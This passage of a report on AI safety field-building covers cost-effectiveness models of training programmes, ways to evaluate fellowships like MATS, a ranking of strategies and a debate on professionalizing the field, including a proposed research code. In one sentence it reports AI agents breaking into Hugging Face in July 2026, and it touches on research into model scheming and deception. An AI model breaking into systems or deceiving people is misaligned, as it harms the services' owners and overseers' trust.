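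The estimates depend even more on how relevant each topic is assumed to be. CAIS counted some topics as 100 times as relevant as robustness and others as worthless, and acknowledged that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance.

The value of future research matters most when comparing students with professionals. Center for AI Safety modellers treated research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, because early researchers can shape a young field. This favours professionals, since a year of research today is then worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks better models will make research 20% more valuable each year would value a year of research today at less than three months of research done eight years from now, which favours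 students.

These estimates can change a lot with their assumptions. When a reader of Arb's assessment asked how AI Safety Camp compared with the programmes CAIS had modelled, Holton converted the camp's result into QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work from each, the result was 333 QARYs per million dollars. After someone pointed out the 20% discount and the low weight given to engineers, Holton cut the figure to about 75, and noted that a three-year delay before people start work would halve that.

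The models also assign no value to work by non-researchers such as politicians and lobbyists, so they can't be used to compare MATS with Horizon. CAIS sponsored the models, but its own summer course, which it had already discontinued, did badly in them. The poor result for Atlas also seems fairly robust. Its organizers were too busy to check the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were unsure, but Atlas still came last because of its cost per student.

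### Comparing people who got in with people who didn't

Economists who study universities face the same problem, since students admitted to a good university would probably have done well elsewhere. One solution is to compare applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly identical except that most of the first group got in, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the university.

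MATS already has much of the data it would need to measure whether its programme worked. For summer 2026, it scored about 2,200 applicants and let roughly the top 600 choose mentors to apply to. Comparing applicants just above and below that cutoff would work poorly, because mentors hardly ever pick anyone who only just cleared it. Mentors later rank the applicants they like, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. It would be better to compare the last people to get an offer from each mentor with the first on that mentor's waiting list.

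Some people on the waiting list later get a place, but the analysis can allow for that. Suppose 90% of people offered a place at first attend, and 30% of those on the waiting list do. If the first group is 12 percentage points more likely to work in AI safety three years later, the effect of attending is about 20 points, which is 12 divided by the difference in attendance (0.6).

The main difficulty is sample size. A study needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share working in AI safety, and about 290 in each group to detect a rise from 70% to 80%. MATS would therefore have to combine several cohorts, and a small fellowship would have to pool its data with others.

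Randomizing would give cleaner results. A programme could admit its clear favourites, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the borderline applicants for the last 20 places. This would lower the quality of the intake only slightly, because application data predict mentors' ratings so poorly that selectors are already partly guessing. Applicants who lost the draw would at least know that the decision was no judgment on their ability, which makes the method less unkind than it might seem.

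Funders could also randomize whole universities. In 2016, Chile randomly chose which schools would join an expanding college-access scheme, which let researchers measure its effect. Chin and Rodskog could draw lots to decide which of the 63 leading American universities without an AI safety group to approach first, then compare how many students from those universities and from the rest apply to fellowships over the next two years.

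Even a perfect experiment on individuals can exaggerate the benefit to the field. If there are only 15 vacancies, a fellowship may help its graduates win jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have had. The graduates will do better than the rejected applicants, but the field will have no more researchers. Employers may get better researchers, so evaluators should also ask them how much worse their next choice would have been.

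Tracking rejected applicants is the easiest improvement. A programme can ask for permission on the application form and look people up two years later, as BlueDot did with its students. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. The form didn't ask when, so the analysis can't compare people who narrowly missed a place with people rejected at the first stage. MATS's analysts have recommended recording this in future.

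Nobody seems to have published a study of an AI safety programme that uses an admission cut-off, a lottery or a systematic follow-up of rejected applicants. The closest is Field's experiment, which randomly assigned readings and measured opinions immediately afterwards, not careers. Cost is a weak justification for this gap, since at the price Arb charged, 100 assessments would cost $1 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the largest programmes, so it could require grantees to follow up rejected applicants and arrange for programmes to pool the results.

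### Which strategies have the best evidence

The table ranks strategies by the strength of the evidence that they change what people work on. Without comparison groups, even the highest-ranked strategies are supported only by weak evidence.

| Rank | Strategy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | University groups | A quarter of 329 respondents named one, and groups can trace members into fellowships and jobs | Interested students may join a group and would have entered the field anyway |
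| 2 | Introductory courses | BlueDot followed a whole class, and the number working in AI safety rose from 18 to 123 | ChatGPT came out in between |
| 3 | Research camps and fellowships | 8 of 101 people tracked from AI Safety Camp plausibly changed direction, and most MATS alumni who reply are in the field | Most participants were already heading there |
| 4 | Career advice and EA conferences | 20% and 12% of respondents named them | Nearly all the evidence is from one survey |
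| 5 | Retreats, and calls with researchers | Detailed testimonials, and participants' own reports of what changed | Selected stories, low response rates and little checking |
| 6 | Policy placements | Most of Horizon's alumni stay in policy or government | Fellows wanted such careers before they applied |
| 7 | Socials and workshops at machine learning conferences | Attendance, and CAIS's models | Nobody checked whether guests changed their research |

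The order of the first three is debatable. BlueDot's follow-up is a better study than the survey because it includes people who didn't enter the field. University groups come first because several kinds of evidence support them. Respondents name them most often, people such as Kaufman and Wu can describe what their group did for them, and they score well above Atlas even in CAIS's models.

A programme can rank high without having a large effect. Policy placements could be worth more than everything ranked above them, since one good clause in a law might matter more than a hundred papers, but nobody could tell this from Horizon's placement figures. New programmes such as the Generator Residency have no rank because their participants haven't had time to produce results. A funder who supported only the top-ranked programmes would mostly be funding what worked for students in 2022.

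## Turning a community into a profession

A programme that reports how many of its graduates work in AI safety has to decide for itself which jobs count. Medical schools don't have this problem, because licensing bodies decide who is a doctor. AI safety has no such body, and people disagree about whether it needs one.

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) drew on the history of 18 occupations to argue that a profession rests on independent expertise and an ideal of service more than on licences or secure jobs. An outsider can usually recognize one by its shared body of knowledge, recognized training, entry standards and code of conduct. A career in a profession also doesn't require a shared ideology, so surgeons who have to agree about anatomy can still disagree about politics.

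### Knowledge, training, entry and conduct

Of the requirements for a profession, AI safety does best on knowledge. It has a large research literature, and readers can trust some of the results without knowing who produced them. For example, Levine directs mathematicians to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, Mario Brčić's collection of computer-checked proofs. But people still disagree about what the field covers, and an exam board would have to settle that before it could write an exam. The simplest definition counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this clashes with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their work. The definition would include research on social bias in language models, for example, which Silva and Oduro normally classed as ethics.

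Training is well organized, but no outside body examines the graduates. Employers value a place at MATS largely because it is hard to get.

Entry standards are the weakest point. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run its organizations or recruit for them. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and one employer received 670 applications for a single post. Five people on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that mostly test familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate has attended. A recruiter had to look for taste, judgment and a distinctive online presence, none of which had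 a shared definition. The interviewees mostly came forward after an earlier article on hiring problems, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented, but the employers' accounts of their own methods are harder to dismiss.

The field also has no binding code of conduct, so people who feel betrayed can only complain. *casebash's Shortform* objected when three people from one forecasting and evaluation organization turned to a new AI startup. Such organizations need staff with varied opinions to counter bias, and outsiders need to be able to share information with them. casebash thought that using that information to profit from the AI boom was "incredibly damaging to trust", and concluded that organizations should be more careful about whom they hire. That would make the field more closed. Law firms can hire people of any opinion because every lawyer has a duty of confidentiality and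 can lose their licence for breaking it.

### Careers outside the movement

Some jobs still depend on shared beliefs. The careers guide *Building the field of AI safety* calls dedication to the cause "critical" for field-building, because committed people find it easier to inspire others. Shared beliefs matter less at the government institutes, universities and ordinary companies that now offer related work, where many applicants have never belonged to effective altruism.

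Attitudes to AI safety at universities have changed quickly. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says it is now a very hot topic with no shortage of students.

The largest number of new jobs may be in companies that use AI rather than build it. *Don’t just aim for frontier labs*, an August 2026 essay by someone who works in software security, cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 AI governance professionals in 45 countries. About 77% of their organizations were working on AI governance. The sample is not neutral, since the respondents work in the field, and about half of them were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, where the job may involve more paperwork than testing. Still,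 a hospital needs competent staff to check whether its triage system fails certain patients, regardless of their views on extinction risk.

The word "safety" has been disappearing from official names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The work doesn't always change with the name, and the British institute has since funded 60 alignment projects. But the new names make it harder for a newcomer to see that jobs at these organizations belong to the same field.

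### The criticism of insularity

The field's founders had good reasons to build their own institutions. Few academics took them seriously, and conferences took months to publish what a forum could publish in a day. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the result as a parallel system in which young researchers can find training, money and readers without leaving the community. LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, serve many of the functions of journals. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on alignment professionally.

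Personal ties connect many of the people involved. When Transformer's article appeared, Paul Christiano was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. He had also founded the organization from which METR grew. The article's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. A profession would have rules about disclosing them, so outsiders wouldn't have to rely on that impression.

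Insularity can also make the research worse. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare research on AI scheming to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. These critics take the risk seriously but worry that the same small group of people, who already expect rogue behaviour, write most of the papers.

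Ordinary peer review might not fix this. Overworked reviewers in machine learning have used ChatGPT for so much of their reviewing that one leading conference expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice. Forum discussions are free to read and often more thorough, but their main weakness is that the people most likely to disagree don't take part.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. The paper calls it an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In the paper's example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job building language models, while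 reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The same community has told the student which problem matters, recommended a career and supplied the evidence.

Much of this is true of any young science, where the same few experts teach the students and review the papers. The more serious charge is that the community's moral convictions have fused with its factual claims. That is a good reason to have outsiders check the claims, but how people came to believe something doesn't establish whether it is true. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* goes further and describes a community that keeps renewing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. This was easier to argue before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave people outside the community their own reasons to worry.

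Insiders have made similar criticisms. Euan McLean asked 17 experts what mistakes the movement had made, in interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety*.

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
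| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and policy | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |

Among those who complained about insularity, two experts thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, pointed out that both groups want independent audits and more testing before release. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) likewise proposes bringing the two fields together through shared problems. Other experts wanted more contact with universities or the social sciences, or less jargon. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that some people kept the field insular deliberately, to exclude anyone they considered irrational.

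The numbers are minimums, because McLean didn't ask everyone about every topic. The sample was small and not representative, and although several interviewees criticized MIRI, nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The most common complaint was also partly out of date, since most of those who criticized the research thought it had improved. Evan Hubinger argued that theory had been the best option when there were no capable models to experiment on.

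### A code for research claims

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes the most detailed remedy so far, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Under the code's eight principles, researchers would share their plans, data and code, report failures and conflicts of interest, and claim no more than their evidence supports. They would have outsiders verify important results, keep their materials usable, and invite others to attack their conclusions. They would also keep a record of what they don't know and explain which decisions a result can support.

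The requirements grow with the stakes:

| Kind of claim | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A guess about why models deceive | Label it as a guess, list the unknowns and disclose conflicts |
| Research | An experiment that other teams build on | Set out the analysis in advance, report null results and provide materials for replication |
| Safety | A method that makes deception rarer | Add an independent replication or hostile test, a report on attempts to break it and an audit of the uncertainties |
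| Deployment | Evidence that a model is safe to release | Follow all eight principles and keep records that outsiders can audit |

When results are too dangerous to publish, a committee that includes an independent reviewer and an outside expert would decide what to withhold. Its members would sign a public notice giving the reason and a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. This is a sensible protection against using danger as an excuse for secrecy.

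Navaie doesn't expect companies to adopt the code voluntarily, because the first to do so would bear costs that its rivals avoided. Conferences could instead reject safety papers that don't comply, and regulators and government buyers could write similar requirements into their rules. Funders could spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Outsiders would have to check safety and deployment claims chosen by lottery, so that companies couldn't shield their strongest claims by presenting them as less important.

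The costs include documentation, outside verification and committee time. Navaie does not estimate them. As a rough estimate, if half of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 went to research, 5 to 10% of that half would be about $9 million to $18 million. At an assumed $100,000 per test, this would pay for 90 to 180 tests a year. Leading conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, so the money would pay to test the most important claims but not routine work.

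The evidence that the field needs the code is suggestive but limited. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. A new paper also can't cite a replication nobody has had time to attempt, so this method misses later checks. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly.

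All eight influential papers in a separate audit scored zero for full reporting and for keeping a structured record of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are 0.75 or 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 means a team checked its own work thoroughly, so outside checks may still be rare. Nobody has tested whether following the code makes research more reliable.

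ECAISA applies to claims, not people, so it wouldn't affect the researchers whose startup angered casebash. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes accrediting the people who audit AI companies. They would first have to show competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn certificates in specialities. An oversight body with varied sources of funding would set the standards, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members. Accrediting auditors looks more practical than licensing everyone in AI safety, because auditing is a specific job in which mistakes would mislead others.

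### The case against a profession

Requiring credentials would exclude some talented people with unusual backgrounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to start the field, never went to university. Formal qualifications also predict performance poorly. One employer in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Computing has faced this question before. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery left a joint effort to turn software engineering into a profession, because it opposed licensing and thought the field wasn't mature enough.

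Strict research standards could exclude people too, because independent researchers can't hire staff to document everything as large companies can. Navaie recognizes this and suggests free computing, shared testing tools and money for replication. Without this support, the code would favour large companies, whose work it is supposed to check.

Another objection is that professionals need employers, and in AI safety many of the best-paid jobs are at companies that build AI. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff combed through research for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This falls far short of the independent expertise that Wilensky considered essential. A professional title wouldn't help much if an employer could still suppress the work.

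Professionals may also become less willing to say that their industry should stop. People with mortgages and pensions have more to lose than student activists, and an association that wants influence with companies has reason to avoid radical demands. But in McLean's interviews, three experts criticized campaigns for a pause and only one supported them, so reluctance to call for a halt already exists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults a technical community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, and professional standards such as a qualifying exam wouldn't build that coalition or win public support.

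### Why standards might still help

A movement without standards has trouble disciplining its members. It can shame people who break an unwritten rule, but it can't give them a fair hearing or tell newcomers in advance what the rule is. Popular members may escape criticism altogether.

The AI safety community also has trouble persuading outsiders. A senator who hears that a model is dangerous can't judge the experiment and may distrust the community that produced it. An independent replication would help, whatever the senator thinks of effective altruism. In FAR.AI's interviews, Richard Ngo said he thought the movement had concentrated too much on gaining money and influence, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from seeking power for its own sake. He wanted it to earn legitimacy through openness and competence instead.

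Banking offers a partial answer to the problem of employers. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators told banks to have their financial models tested by staff independent of the people who built them. The testers still work for the bank, but regulators expect them to challenge their colleagues. AI companies could have similar teams, with outside auditors to check that managers don't overrule them.

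Accountability could also make professionals more willing to call for a halt. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) notes that computing, unlike civil engineering, has no widely accepted way to hold a named professional answerable for the work. If a law required an accredited evaluator to approve each new frontier model, the evaluator could delay a release by refusing to sign. At present, a company can release a model even if a worried employee objects.
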